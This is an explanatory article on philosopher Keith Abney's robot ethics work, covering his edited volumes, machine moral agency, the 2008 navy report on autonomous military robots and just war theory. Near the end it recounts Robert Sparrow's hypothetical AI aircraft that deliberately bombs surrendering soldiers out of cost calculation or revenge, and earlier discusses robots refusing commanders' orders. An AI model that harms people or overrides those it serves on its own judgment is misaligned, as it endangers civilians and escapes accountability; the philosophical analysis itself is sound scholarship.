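# Keith Abney on robot ethics, autonomous weapons and machine moral agency

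## Who Keith Abney is and what he means by robot ethics

Keith Abney is a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, San Luis Obispo (Cal Poly), who writes on the ethics of robots, war and space settlement. Since 2008 he has worked, often with co-authors, on whether a machine can be a moral agent, whether armed forces may send autonomous robots to fight, and how much risk from a new technology people should accept. These questions are loosely called "robot ethics", a term that Abney, among others, has tried to define.

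### Career and the Cal Poly group

Abney's Cal Poly staff page lists a bachelor's degree in philosophy from Emory University, a master's in theology from Fuller Theological Seminary, and two master's degrees from the University of Notre Dame, one in philosophy and one in the history and philosophy of science. He also completed everything for a Notre Dame doctorate in philosophy except the dissertation. He is a senior lecturer at Cal Poly and has taught logic, ethics, business ethics, and the philosophy of science and of biology. He won awards for his lecturing in 2002 and 2010. His writing sometimes draws on theology. In a 2009 review of *The Case against Perfection*, Michael Sandel's book against genetic enhancement, he complained that Sandel's view "combines bad theology with bad virtue ethics", according to the abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers.

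Abney is also a senior fellow of Cal Poly's Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group, a think tank in the philosophy department directed by philosophy professor Patrick Lin. The group formed in 2007, when very few researchers in the United States studied the ethics of technology, according to Cal Poly's *Early Detection Systems for Technology Ethics*. Its first subject was nanotechnology. Mustang News, the student newspaper, reports in *Cal Poly professors lay the groundwork for emerging technology and sciences* that the Iraq War raised interest in military robots, and that Lin then began working with Abney and a former engineering professor from the University of Southern California. The report that Lin, Abney and the engineering professor, George Bekey, wrote for the US Navy came out in December 2008.

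Much of what Abney has published since is joint work of this kind, including sponsored reports on enhancing soldiers and on cyberattacks. In the most recent of the large reports, *Outer Space Cyberattacks*, Lin, Abney and colleagues (2024) argue that public discussion keeps returning to a couple of generic scenarios, the hacked satellite and the jammed signal, and that defenders who imagine nothing else will be taken by surprise. As a remedy, they offer a table of possibilities called the ICARUS matrix, which can generate more than four million scenario prompts, and they develop 42 of these into short descriptions. They count attacks on any part of a space system, including equipment on the ground. This covers the attack on the satellite internet company Viasat about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, which hit modems and routers but nothing in orbit. Abney was still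 using the topic in teaching in April 2025, when it appeared as an example in the slides for his public lecture *AI/Robots and Ethics*. The slides also mention his seat on the bioethics committee of a local hospital.

### The two edited volumes

Abney is probably best known as an editor. He edited *Robot Ethics: The Ethical and Social Implications of Robotics* with Lin and Bekey. MIT Press released the book in December 2011, though it is usually dated 2012. According to the preface, which Lin posted under the title *Robot ethics book released by MIT Press*, writing on the subject was scattered across journals, books, magazines and websites, and the editors wanted one volume that a student, policymaker or engineer could read without much background in robotics or ethics.

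Its 22 chapters are arranged so that each topic leads to the next. After three introductory chapters, one of them Abney's survey of ethical theory, the book covers programming ethics into robots, the most obvious way to control their behavior. The hardest case for that approach is a robot built for war, so the next chapters cover military robots and then the law that might govern them, which leads to privacy. Robots intrude on privacy partly because people let them into their homes and grow attached to them, so the chapters that follow cover emotional bonds, sex and care. The last full part is about whether robots themselves could have rights, and the book ends with an epilogue by Abney and the Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio.

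The review of *Robot Ethics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews praised the book's clear organization and called the epilogue excellent. But it found the law section disjointed, because its three chapters covered topics from the governance of military robots to household privacy without room to discuss either properly. Brad Allenby, an engineer and ethicist who reviewed the book for *Nature*, saw value in the contributors' sometimes sharp disagreements, as ASU News' *Robot advances raise ethical, cultural questions for society* reports.

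Oxford University Press published the successor, *Robot Ethics 2.0: From Autonomous Cars to Artificial Intelligence*, in 2017. Ryan Jenkins, another Cal Poly philosopher, replaced Bekey as co-editor with Lin and Abney, although Bekey co-wrote a chapter. According to an abstract of the book, which one research catalog lists under the chapter *The Internet of Things and Dual Layers of Ethical Concern* (2017), the editors wanted a second volume because of events since the first. Campaigns had begun against killer robots and sex robots, a robot car had killed its driver, and police had used a robot carrying a bomb to kill a sniper.

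The new book has 24 chapters in four equal parts: moral and legal responsibility, trust between people and robots, applications "from love to war", and the future of AI and robotics. Oxford University Press says in its description that autonomous cars replace military robots as the leading case study because they raise questions of liability, psychology and trust all at once. The publisher also promises new voices, and only four contributors to the first volume wrote chapters for the second: Bekey, Jason Borenstein, Steve Petersen and Abney himself, whose chapter is on robots in space.

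The Philosophers' Magazine called the authors "concerned but not alarmist". In the journal *Erkenntnis*, Agnė Alijauskaitė (2022) recommended the collection even to readers outside the field, but praised the writing in only "a decent amount" of the articles, according to lines quoted on The Portobello Bookshop's page for the book.

### A map of the problems

Lin, Abney and Bekey published a shorter overview, "Robot Ethics: Mapping the Issues for a Mechanized World", in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2011. Lin explains in the blog post *Robot Ethics: A Crash Course* that it grew out of the first volume's introductory chapter. The paper groups the problems into safety and errors, law and ethics, and social impact.

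Other work by Abney and his colleagues from those years includes an example for each group. For safety and errors, the navy report cites a *Wired* story from October 2007 about a robot cannon that killed nine people and wounded fourteen. For law and ethics, the report discusses who is responsible when an autonomous machine causes unlawful harm, with candidates ranging from the manufacturer to the field commander to the machine itself. For social impact, Matthias Scheutz warns in the 2012 book that people form emotional bonds with robots that feel nothing in return, and that a company could exploit the bond by having the robot talk its owner into buying things.

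The headings work better for classifying questions than incidents, because one incident can fall under several of them. Nine deaths from a faulty gun are both an engineering failure and a liability case, and they may well change how the public feels about armed machines. A reader who treats the headings as a list of separate problems for separate experts will miss this overlap.

### Robot, autonomy, moral agent

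None of this goes far without an agreed idea of what a robot is. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, could find no standard definition on the websites of the main robotics organizations, so they stipulated one. A robot is a powered machine that senses, thinks and acts. Each word excludes something:

- "Powered" rules out a sensor that drifts on the wind and drops its payload when a switch trips.
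- "Acts" rules out a laptop, which cannot exert much force on the world around it.
- "Thinks" rules out a coffee machine, and also a toy car on a remote control, since the child makes all the decisions.

The US Air Force's Predator drone counts as a robot because it makes some navigational decisions on its own, although people mostly steer it remotely. An ordinary land mine does not, but a future mine might if it could tell one target from another and do something other than explode.

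In practice, the "thinks" criterion means that the machine decides some things without an operator. The authors qualify the word as thinking "in a deliberative, non-mechanical sense", which sounds like a large claim. But they explain it through their next definition, autonomy, where they decline to say whether machines can really think.

Lin and colleagues call a machine autonomous if, once someone has switched it on, it can operate in the real world without external control for extended periods, at least in some areas of operation. They state explicitly that they are not referring to free will, personhood or moral responsibility. Moral agency is much more demanding, because it requires the ability to make moral judgments and to choose one's actions accordingly. A cart that finds its own way around a hospital all night delivering linen is autonomous in their sense, even if it has never made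 a moral judgment. They allow that some robots may turn out to be moral agents, but their definition of a robot does not require it.

They also consider the main theories of ethics as possible guides for programmers. Deontology holds that acting morally means doing one's duty by following rules that apply whatever the results. Consequentialism judges an act by the good and harm it causes. Virtue ethics asks what a person of good character, with traits such as honesty or courage, would do.

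### Three senses of "robot ethics"

In their epilogue to the 2012 volume, "Roboethics: The Applied Ethics for a New Science", Veruggio and Abney point out that people use "robot ethics" for at least three different things. To tell them apart, suppose a care robot looks after an elderly man at home and receives his test results, which are bad. He asks how the tests went, and the robot tells him his doctor will call in the morning.

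Robot ethics can mean, first, a branch of applied ethics, like bioethics, that studies how robots affect people and society. Its subject is human conduct. Someone working in this field would ask whether a clinic should put a machine in that position at all, whether the arrangement respects the man's dignity, and whether only poorer patients will get their news this way while others see a nurse. Veruggio and Abney emphasize the rights of the weakest and what they call the "robotics divide", the danger that robots will widen existing inequalities or create new ones.

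"Robot ethics" can also mean the moral code that programmers build into the machine. In this sense, the care robot is judged by whether it followed its instructions about bad news. If the rule is to leave a diagnosis to the doctor, the robot behaved as it should. If a software bug had made it read out the results, people could say that it acted wrongly, but only in the sense of doing something it was not supposed to do. The robot is not aware of its code and is, in the epilogue's phrase, "just following orders".

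The ethical theories matter here because someone has to write the robot's rule, and the theories disagree about what it should be. A strict duty not to lie would permit the robot's evasive but true answer and forbid it to say that all was well. A consequentialist programmer would want to know how patients fare when they wait a night for the truth. Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves argue in the second volume that the code ought to be consequentialist precisely because robots are not moral agents. They add that it does not follow that people may build such robots. The Philosophers' Magazine singles out their chapter as philosophically rich.

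Veruggio and Abney's account of programmed morality treats obeying the code as if it were the same as doing what the robot ought to do, which is true only when the code is good. If the clinic had written a rule that patients over eighty must never learn of a terminal illness, a robot that hid the diagnosis from a patient for months would be obeying perfectly and still wronging him. They partly acknowledge this problem when they list a lack of foresight about the conditions of use among the reasons a robot might act immorally, since a robot can fail in that way without breaking any instruction. The natural solution is to blame whoever wrote or approved the rule, which makes the matter one of applied ethics and human conduct again.

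The most ambitious meaning of "robot ethics" is a morality of the robot's own. Such a robot would understand its situation from a first-person point of view, reason about whether the man should hear the results tonight, and freely choose. It would be a full moral agent, and it, rather than its designers, builders and programmers, would be personally responsible for keeping quiet. The story doesn't require such a robot. A machine with a single line of instructions could give the same evasive answer, and an observer could not tell the difference from the answer alone.

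Peter Asaro (2006) had already divided the field three ways in *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, separating the ethical systems built into robots, the ethics of the people who design and use them, and the ethics of how people treat them. The first two correspond closely to Veruggio and Abney's programmed code and applied ethics. The third category in the epilogue is the robot's capacity to choose, and how people treat robots has no separate heading. The two topics are connected, since a machine that could really choose its own morality would have a serious claim to decent treatment. But Asaro imagined robots moving gradually along a continuum from amoral things to fully autonomous moral agents, while in the epilogue full agency depends on self-conscious, rational choice.

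The question in the epilogue that most interested the reviewers in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews was when a machine would cross that line. They wrote that many contributors to the book alluded to this question but none seemed to have properly solved it. They expected an answer to make the disputes over responsibility and rights much easier, but conceded that nobody could give one without first taking a position on most of those disputes.

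## Can a robot be a moral agent?

Abney's chapter in the 2012 volume, "Robotics, Ethical Theory, and Metaethics: A Guide for the Perplexed", has a central section headed "The Requirements of Moral Personhood". The heading links the question of whether a robot could be a moral agent to the question of whether it could be a person, meaning a being with full moral standing, human or not. The 2008 navy report, which Abney wrote with Lin and Bekey, discusses both questions and what programmers and courts should do in the meantime.

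### What moral agency requires

Lin and colleagues think that reasoning alone may not make a robot a moral agent. A robot that deals with people may also need emotional intelligence, consciousness, an understanding of what words mean, and the ability to work out what others want and intend. It may even need to feel pain or empathy. Their main reason is that emotions and social skills give people information that moral choices depend on. For example, a robot medic that can't tell when a patient is frightened is missing a relevant fact. This leaves open whether a machine could get the same information without having feelings.

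Free choice is the most demanding requirement. Following Immanuel Kant, the authors tie moral responsibility to the freedom to choose one's own goals in life, which they call Kantian autonomy. They don't rule out that a machine could someday have it, and they mention but don't answer the philosophers who think humans are just complicated robots. But they argue that nobody could yet justify the risk of building a machine with this freedom.

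They are similarly cautious about personhood, writing that a robot might someday count as a person, but probably not soon. They cite a 1992 thought experiment by Lawrence Solum in which an AI manages a trust. Solum concluded that an AI could in principle become a legal person, but that it was unclear how anyone would know when that had happened.

### Rules, learning and a mixture

Many robots don't need any of this. If designers can foresee every situation a robot will meet, they can program the right response to each, and the robot is then "operationally moral". If its surroundings are too complicated to foresee, the robot needs some ability of its own to weigh moral considerations, which is called "functional morality". Lin and colleagues credit much of this discussion to Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines*. The division of design methods into top-down, bottom-up and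 hybrid also comes from Wallach and Allen, as a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains.

A top-down designer picks an ethical theory and turns it into an algorithm. Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics are the famous example. A robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey humans unless that breaks the first law, and it must protect itself unless that breaks either of the others. Lin and colleagues list ways in which this goes wrong:

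- A robot that doesn't know the water is contaminated can serve someone a glass of it.
- If the law covers only harm that the robot knows about, a criminal can split a murder among several robots. One places the dynamite, another attaches the cord and a third lights it.
- The ban on harmful inaction could have robots constantly interrupting people to save them from small risks, such as working near an X-ray machine.
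- Without that ban, a robot could start an automatic gun, watch a civilian wander into the line of fire and let the gun run.

A robot that obeyed Asimov's first law could not fight in a war. The authors blame deontology for the dynamite case, because the robots follow their rules perfectly and the result is still terrible. This explanation is doubtful, since the first law is about results. According to Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper read a paper about an "Asimovian" robot and classed the machine as consequentialist. The robots in the dynamite case lack knowledge, and a consequentialist robot without that knowledge would do no better.

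Utilitarianism, the main consequentialist theory, looks easier to program because it requires the machine to choose whatever does the most good for the most people. But the machine has to predict the results of each option, which Lin and colleagues doubt anyone can do accurately even in the short term. The designer must also decide how to represent good and harm as numbers, how far ahead the machine should look, and whose welfare counts. The robot may still be calculating when the time to act has passed. Their other objection, which more computing power would not remove, is that a utilitarian calculation might justify executing an innocent person to prevent a deadly riot. They also point out that humans get by on rough estimates and that a robot only has to do as well as humans, which weakens their computational objection.

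Bottom-up designers let the machine learn. They may reward good behavior, or run many versions of a program and breed from the best. Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that programmers should simulate a child's mind and then educate it. Deciding what to reward is still difficult, because a designer who wants the most moral program to survive already needs a way to measure morality. Learned behavior also comes without an explanation of why the machine chose it. In 2008 Abney and his coauthors expected machine learning to stay rudimentary for the immediate future, but that prediction is now out of date. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler 2025) notes that some existing AI systems already use even moral concepts accurately and appropriately.

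The navy report recommends a hybrid of fixed rules and learning, modeled on a child's inherited dispositions and later upbringing. It draws on virtue ethics, in which virtues depend partly on one's role. Good eyesight is a virtue in a rifleman, and a military robot should be fierce to enemies, helpful to allies and reliable in telling them apart. For the foreseeable future, the report recommends aiming only for a "virtuous partial character" and keeping the robot out of situations that this character can't handle.

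In practice, the robot's character would consist largely of the laws of war and the rules of engagement, programmed in and "steadfastly obeyed". This brings back much of the rigidity the authors had criticized in top-down design. Learning would make the robot more skilled at applying the rules, but protection against unforeseen cases would come mostly from the people who decide where to send it. Wallach and Allen later judged their own work similarly. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, in their chapter of the 2012 volume they pleaded "guilty as charged" to encouraging the illusion of a technological fix, and wished they had thought more about human responsibility for the settings in which robots work.

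The authors still think a machine with limited moral ability is better than an "ethically blind" one. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan review the arguments against developing artificial moral agents and also conclude that there are strong reasons to continue.

### The slave morality argument

Lin and colleagues have one more argument against deontology, which they describe as "apparently conclusive". It depends on what they call a "slave morality", meaning that the robot has no ends of its own and serves those of its commander. (Nietzsche used the same phrase for something else.) The argument runs roughly as follows:

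1. Armed forces will build robots to follow commands. Such a robot can choose the means to its goals but not the goals.
2. Kantian autonomy requires choosing one's own goals, so the robot lacks it.
3. For a deontologist, every question about the robot's ethics is then really a question about the commander's ethics, and there is no such thing as robot ethics.
4. But robot ethics is crucially about the consequences of using robots, and strict deontology demands obedience to the rules whatever the consequences.
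5. So deontology is the wrong theory for autonomous military robots.

The first premise assumes a program in two parts, one that learning can revise and another that holds the goals and the laws of war and that nothing can overwrite. But training shapes a large language model's goals and skills in the same network, so engineers can't simply lock the part that contains the orders. A robot run by such a model might be perfectly obedient, but its makers would need evidence of that from its behavior.

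The distinction between means and ends also raises a problem. Suppose a commander orders a soldier to clear a building, and the soldier burns it down with a family inside. The soldier chose only the means but is still a murderer. The reply in a later chapter is that even a human slave can refuse an order, whereas a properly programmed robot could disobey only by mistake. This is reasonable, but it makes responsibility depend on the power to refuse, which is different from choosing one's goals in life.

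The fourth premise is the weakest. Reilly-Cooper thinks, and guesses most moral philosophers agree, that any plausible moral theory must pay at least some attention to consequences. A deontologist can hold that commanders have a duty not to endanger bystanders carelessly, and following that duty requires asking what a weapon is likely to do. Applying Kant's principle that people must never be treated merely as means can also require considering consequences. If a commander tests an unreliable robot gun in a crowded market, this counts as using the shoppers partly because of what the gun is likely to do. The argument therefore works only against a deontologist who ignores consequences altogether.

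The authors present the third step as a problem for deontology, but three chapters later they adopt it themselves, calling the robot a tool and saying that the commanding officer is "rightly to blame" for its crimes. This is their reply to Robert Sparrow, who argues that nobody could be held responsible for war crimes by such a robot. They add that a robot without Kantian autonomy can't be responsible under virtue ethics either, so their preferred theory has the same supposed defect.

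The step seems true, or nearly true, and harmless. It rules out a morality of the robot's own, but people still have to decide how to use robots and what code to give them, and a deontologist can have plenty to say about both. Its only fault is that it names just the commander. If a programmer deliberately miscodes the robot, or a manufacturer sells a faulty one without the commander's knowledge, the navy report itself shifts the blame to that programmer or manufacturer.

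This is much less comfortable if the robot is a person. In his chapter in the 2012 volume, Steve Petersen imagines a machine that makes artificial persons to order, including some designed to be servants. He considers several cases and can't always shake the feeling that there is "something ethically fishy" about it, as quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

### A robot in court

Courts will have to deal with robots whether or not philosophers settle what they are. The legal chapter of the navy report, which credits Peter Asaro's contribution, suggests several ways to do this. Suppose a hospital's linen cart learns from experience that a shortcut through a ward saves two minutes. One night it takes the shortcut, runs into a patient and breaks his hip.

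The simplest approach is to treat the cart as a product, like a toaster. If the manufacturer knew that the camera worked badly in dim light and kept quiet, it failed to warn its customers. If it did not know but should have foreseen the danger, it failed to take proper care. A recognized defense is that every other manufacturer does the same. The court could divide the fault, perhaps assigning 60% to the manufacturer, 10% to the camera supplier and 30% to the hospital, which ran the cart in a ward it was not designed for. In many places, all three would still be equally responsible for compensating the patient.

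But nobody programmed the shortcut, and when machines learn, it is harder to say what their makers should have foreseen. Lin and colleagues suggest that the law may come to treat some robots as "quasi-agents", with only some of the rights and duties of a person. Children already have a similar status, since they can't sign contracts but the law against murder protects them. Adults can also have diminished responsibility, for instance if someone drugged them against their will. Another model is the talent agent, whose signature on a contract binds the athlete. Under this model, the cart would act for the hospital, and the hospital would be responsible for the shortcut. They warn that such a law could scare owners away from robots or protect manufacturers from the consequences of bad design.

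The comparison with children has limits. A court excuses a child partly because the child's moral judgment is still developing, while the cart has none. Quasi-agency shows that the law can give something partial status, but someone still has to bear the responsibility that the cart does not.

Punishing the cart would be harder still. Lin and colleagues discuss three purposes of punishment, and each requires a moral agent. Retribution settles a wrongdoer's debt to society, which exists only if the wrongdoer is guilty. Reform improves a wrongdoer's character, whereas retraining the cart would only be a repair. Deterrence would require other carts to recognize themselves in the punished one and choose differently. A software update could stop every cart from using the shortcut without deterring any of them. Scrapping the cart would be a precaution, like destroying a dangerous animal. Companies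 have no bodies to imprison, but they exist to make money, so a fine gives them a reason to change. No penalty would obviously do the same for a linen cart.

It remains an open question whether engineers could make genuine punishment of robots possible. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* proposes "machine guilt", an internal state that prompts a robot to revise its picture of the world after a mistake. This would help the robot learn, but human guilt, as the article defines it, also involves caring about having done wrong. *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* argues that holding someone responsible doesn't require them to have full moral autonomy, only sensitivity to praise and blame, including the "sting" of disapproval. Whether a machine that feels nothing could have this sensitivity is part of a larger dispute about consciousness.

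### Does a moral agent need to be conscious?

Talbot, Jenkins and Purves base their case for consequentialist code on the claim that robots are not moral agents. In Semler's summary, they hold that because robots are not conscious, they can't make moral decisions or act for reasons.

Suppose that a robot could save five people from a runaway truck by shoving a bystander into its path. Most deontologists would forbid a person to do this. But if the robot is not an agent, it has no duties to break, and the shove is more like a rockfall than a murder. The only moral comparison left is between one death and five. The programmer is an agent, though, and may violate a duty by writing code that will kill the bystander. This would explain why Talbot, Jenkins and Purves deny that people are free to build such robots just because the robots have no duties.

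If they are right, the navy report's "virtuous" robot has no more character than a consequentialist one, and programming virtue is just programming a pattern of behavior. Their own proposal is open to the report's objections to utilitarianism, including that it could justify executing an innocent person to stop a riot. Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, also conclude that people may sometimes program a machine to do what would be wrong for a human. One of their arguments depends on predictability instead of consciousness. People can know in advance how a machine will behave, and knowing this can change what they do.

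Semler rejects the premise that agency requires consciousness. By consciousness she means felt experience, such as the way pain hurts. She agrees that a moral agent needs information to be available for memory and reasoning, but a machine might have that without feeling anything. She then goes through four abilities that moral agency requires and argues that none of them depends on feeling:

- **Intentional action** requires beliefs, desires and intentions. A person can believe that Switzerland is a country without any accompanying sensation.
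- **Moral concepts** include pain, but people also think about other people's pain, which they don't feel.
- **Responding to moral reasons** means noticing them, weighing them and being ready to decide differently if the facts change.
- **Moral understanding** means being able to explain why something is wrong and apply the explanation to new cases. People understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although they can't imagine being one.

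Semler replies to Talbot, Jenkins and Purves that they never explain why a lack of consciousness would rule out moral agency. Purves and Jenkins had argued earlier, with Bradley Strawser, that nobody can reduce morality to a code. Semler answers that if that is the obstacle, it concerns how engineers program machines, and a machine without feelings need not follow a rulebook.

The octopus example is less persuasive because the people in it have all felt pain themselves. Carissa Véliz argues that a moral agent needs some such experience, even if it is only a general sense of pleasure and pain. Semler concedes that nothing that exists now has moral understanding without consciousness, and that her claim is speculative to that extent. She also imagines a being that behaves exactly like a human but feels nothing. It harms someone, knows that this was wrong, explains why and offers compensation.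 She sees no good reason to deny that it is responsible. But her opponents would deny that such a being knows it did wrong, so the example assumes part of what she needs to prove. Her claim to have shifted the burden of proof to her opponents is easier to defend.

Other recent work also questions the importance of consciousness. *Artificial Persons* (2026) lists several philosophers who think that an AI system could have well-being, moral standing or personhood without it. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) leaves open whether full moral agency requires it.

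The navy report says that a moral agent, however one defines the term, must be something that can be punished. If Semler is right, there may be moral agents that cannot be punished. Such an agent could deserve blame without being able to suffer, and a court might be able to impose only compensation and correction on it.

For present AI systems, the slave morality argument implies that a system pursuing goals set by other people is not a moral agent, however well it chooses the means, and that those people are responsible for it. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves would also deny agency to any system that is not conscious. They would want its code to aim at the best results, and would treat the decision to build it as a separate moral question. Semler excludes simple chatbots and expects real artificial moral agents to take a long time to develop, but she would not exclude a more advanced system just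 because it lacks feeling. Someone would have to check whether it can act on moral reasons and explain them in unfamiliar cases. A system that passed might still be unsuitable for sentencing criminals, but its critics would have to explain why that job requires the ability to feel.

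## May autonomous robots fight in a just war?

The navy report focuses on battlefield robots because its authors thought they were perhaps the most controversial kind. The US Office of Naval Research funded the work, and the Cal Poly group released it publicly in February 2009. In the press release, Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group's *Ethics Report on Autonomous Military Robots Released* (2009), Lin said people were generally surprised to learn how much robots already did in the military.

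Lin and colleagues listed seven forces behind military robotics and the need for ethical guidance, including misconduct by soldiers, earlier failures of machines and public fears about robots. Another was time pressure. Congress wanted a third of deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015, and Lin and colleagues feared that the rush would produce badly designed machines. The word "ethics" did not appear in the Defense Department's plan for unmanned systems up to 2032. They warned that ignoring the risks could provoke a public backlash like the one against genetically modified food, and said they wanted to guide the research rather than hold it back.

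They also admit that a military could use its ethicists as an excuse to carry on regardless. They suggest judging its sincerity partly by how much it spends on such research. That is a poor test, because an organization that only wanted an excuse would pay for the research too.

### The case for robot soldiers

The report starts from a "presumptive case" for robots, one that stands unless the objections defeat it. The most obvious benefit is that robots can replace soldiers in dangerous jobs. Roadside bombs had caused over 40% of US casualties in Iraq since 2003, and according to news reports, American robots in Iraq and Afghanistan had neutralized 10,000 of them by 2007. But this evidence supports using robots in general, not autonomous ones in particular. A robot can dispose of bombs without being allowed to choose whom to shoot, and in 2008 most military robots, if not all, were at best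 semi-autonomous.

The argument for letting robots make lethal decisions depends more on how badly people sometimes behave. Robots don't panic or avenge their friends. They could also record what the soldiers around them do, which might discourage atrocities. Lin and colleagues cite a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating a civilian unnecessarily. Over a third thought torture should be allowed to save a comrade's life, and fewer than half said they would report a team member for unethical behavior.

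The report takes its standard for robots from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech. Under this standard, a robot only has to do better than human soldiers, particularly at obeying the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and need not be infallible. Lin and colleagues call this a low standard, though an important one.

The standard is reasonable, but the survey doesn't show that it is easy to meet. A robot that never takes revenge could still kill more civilians than a human soldier does if it often mistook civilians for fighters. The survey covers faults robots would lack, but the report has no comparable figures for the mistakes they would make. Robots might also repeat one another's mistakes more than soldiers do, since every robot with the same software could misread the same situation.

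### A house with children inside

Just war theory has separate principles for starting a war, for fighting it and for what comes afterwards. Lin and colleagues concentrate on the fighting, because they think robots are very unlikely to start wars in the near future. The principle of discrimination requires fighters to distinguish combatants from civilians and never to kill civilians intentionally. Proportionality forbids more violence than the military goal requires. An army may use artillery to drive an enemy off a hillside, for instance, but not a nuclear weapon.

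Since civilians die even in wars that follow these rules, the theory also needs the doctrine of double effect. Under this doctrine, an attack that will foreseeably kill civilians can be permissible if it is otherwise legitimate, the deaths are neither its aim nor its means, and the goal is important enough to compensate for them. The just war theorist Michael Walzer adds that soldiers must take precautions to protect civilians, even at greater risk to themselves.

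In one of the report's examples, a commander orders a robot to attack a house where insurgents, who are legitimate targets, are hiding. The robot's sensors can see through walls and detect many children inside. The principle of discrimination forbids aiming at the children but doesn't by itself rule out the attack, since nobody intends their deaths and the deaths would not help to win the battle.

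The remaining question is whether killing the insurgents justifies the children's deaths. Lin and colleagues ask whether an army may kill one high-ranking combatant if five civilians will die too, and they concede that nobody has settled such questions precisely. A human officer can get by with a vague rule, but a robot may need a number. Earlier in their report, they say it is "easy to imagine" that tested robots would use no more force than necessary. Even if that is right, a robot could use the smallest bomb that would destroy the house and still be wrong to drop it.

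Walzer's requirement makes the robot more attractive because it has no life to lose and could go through the door, whereas human soldiers might understandably prefer to shell the house from a distance. Arkin thinks robots could be better than people at accepting risk for the sake of civilians. Once inside, the robot might mistakenly shoot a girl running toward it after her ball. Lin and colleagues point out that a frightened soldier could make the same mistake, and they suspect a robot would be less likely to.

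An army might want its robot to defend itself, because the machine could cost millions of dollars and an enemy who captured it could reprogram it. Lin and colleagues recognize that giving the robot the means to do so would weaken one of the main safeguards for civilians, which is that it would hold fire even when threatened.

If the robot is expendable enough to be shot at while it disarms the insurgents, killing them may be unnecessary. John Canning of the Naval Surface Warfare Center proposed that robots should target only weapons, not the people holding them. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey replied that a robot might not be able to tell a weapon from a child's ice cream cone.

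In the report's version of the story, the robot refuses to attack the house because its rules require it to minimize civilian casualties. Lin and colleagues leave open whether the robot or the officer should prevail. Elsewhere they count robots' ability to refuse illegal orders as a substantial advantage. But in defending the "slave morality", they say that a properly programmed robot could disobey only by mistake.

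These claims are consistent only if the laws of war rank above the commander's orders in the robot's program. The robot that spares the house is then obeying whoever set that ranking. This is probably the right design, but it gives the commander less control over the robot than their account of responsibility suggests.

### Would cheaper wars start more easily?

Even robots that behave perfectly in battle could make war more common. Asaro, Sparrow and Sharkey all worry that leaders will go to war more readily if fewer of their own soldiers will die. Under just war theory, war must be a last resort, and the fear of casualties is one reason leaders treat it as one.

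Lin and colleagues reply that robots don't change whether a particular war is in self-defense, proportionate or a last resort. They also argue that the same objection would apply to better armor and battlefield medicine, which make war less horrible too, and nobody thinks armies should go back to bayonets to keep war horrible. They add that a sufficiently powerful robot army might deter attacks, although they admit that it might instead start an arms race.

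The first reply doesn't really answer the worry, because the principles can stay the same while leaders violate them more often. The comparison with armor is stronger, but it defeats only the claim that making war easier to wage is always a decisive objection to a technology. Someone can count this as a real drawback of both armor and robots and still think that only armor is worth it.

Blanchard and Taddeo (2022), in *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum*, are also unconvinced by the objection, partly because nobody can calculate how a weapon will affect a whole series of future wars when each war changes how long and severe the next one is. They add that people on both sides of the debate confuse proportionality with precision. Even if a weapon has a small blast radius, whether a war is proportionate depends on its purpose and everything it destroys.

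They argue that the principles for starting a war are the wrong ones for judging a weapon. If they are right, the worry that autonomous weapons will make war easier to start is better treated as a prediction about politics, and it could still be a good reason for a treaty. They don't conclude that autonomous weapons are acceptable, or that the feared rush to war will never happen.

### Abney's chapter of 2013

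Abney was the sole author of a 14-page chapter on the subject, *Autonomous Robots and the Future of Just war Theory*, in the *Routledge handbook of ethics and war* (2013). Blanchard and Taddeo quote two passages from its opening pages. In one, Abney writes that new military capabilities change people's understanding of what war is and when they should wage it, and so require "clarifications, if not wholesale revisions, to ethical concepts and theories".

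This goes further than the navy report. Lin and colleagues expected robots to make just war theory more sophisticated, but they mostly took its principles as given and asked whether a robot could satisfy them. Jonathan Parry (2015), reviewing the *Routledge Handbook of Ethics and War*, complained that several essays, which he didn't name, applied general principles to cases like a checklist, when the interesting question was what the principles should be. Abney's remark at least recognizes that the principles may have to change.

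The other passage says robots will make war "less terrible and therefore more tempting" to political leaders. Blanchard and Taddeo present this as Abney's own objection to autonomous weapons. But nearly the same sentence appears in the navy report, where it summarizes the argument of Asaro and others, and the next sentence says the argument "has multiple flaws". Unless Abney had changed his mind by 2013, he was probably again describing a view he rejected.

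### Who answers for a robot's crime?

The most influential objection to autonomous weapons concerns blame. In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The AI has identified them correctly. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or wants revenge for robots that the enemy destroyed. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

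Sparrow considers each possible defendant:

- **The programmers** may have warned the military that the system could attack the wrong targets. More importantly, they built it to learn and make its own choices, so they can't control or predict everything it does. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.
- **The commander** accepts the risk of sending the weapon, as an officer does who orders artillery fire. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders don't determine what it attacks.
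- **The machine** is a suitable target for blame only if people could punish it, which requires that it could suffer. A machine that could suffer in the right way would be a person, and sending it to die in place of a soldier would no longer have the same point.

Sparrow thinks a just war requires that someone can answer for each death. Otherwise an army treats its enemies like vermin, and their families can't find out who killed them and why. Armies could declare the commander responsible, but then they might punish an officer for something beyond the officer's control. Requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but Sparrow expects fast combat and vulnerable communication links to push armies to drop that requirement.

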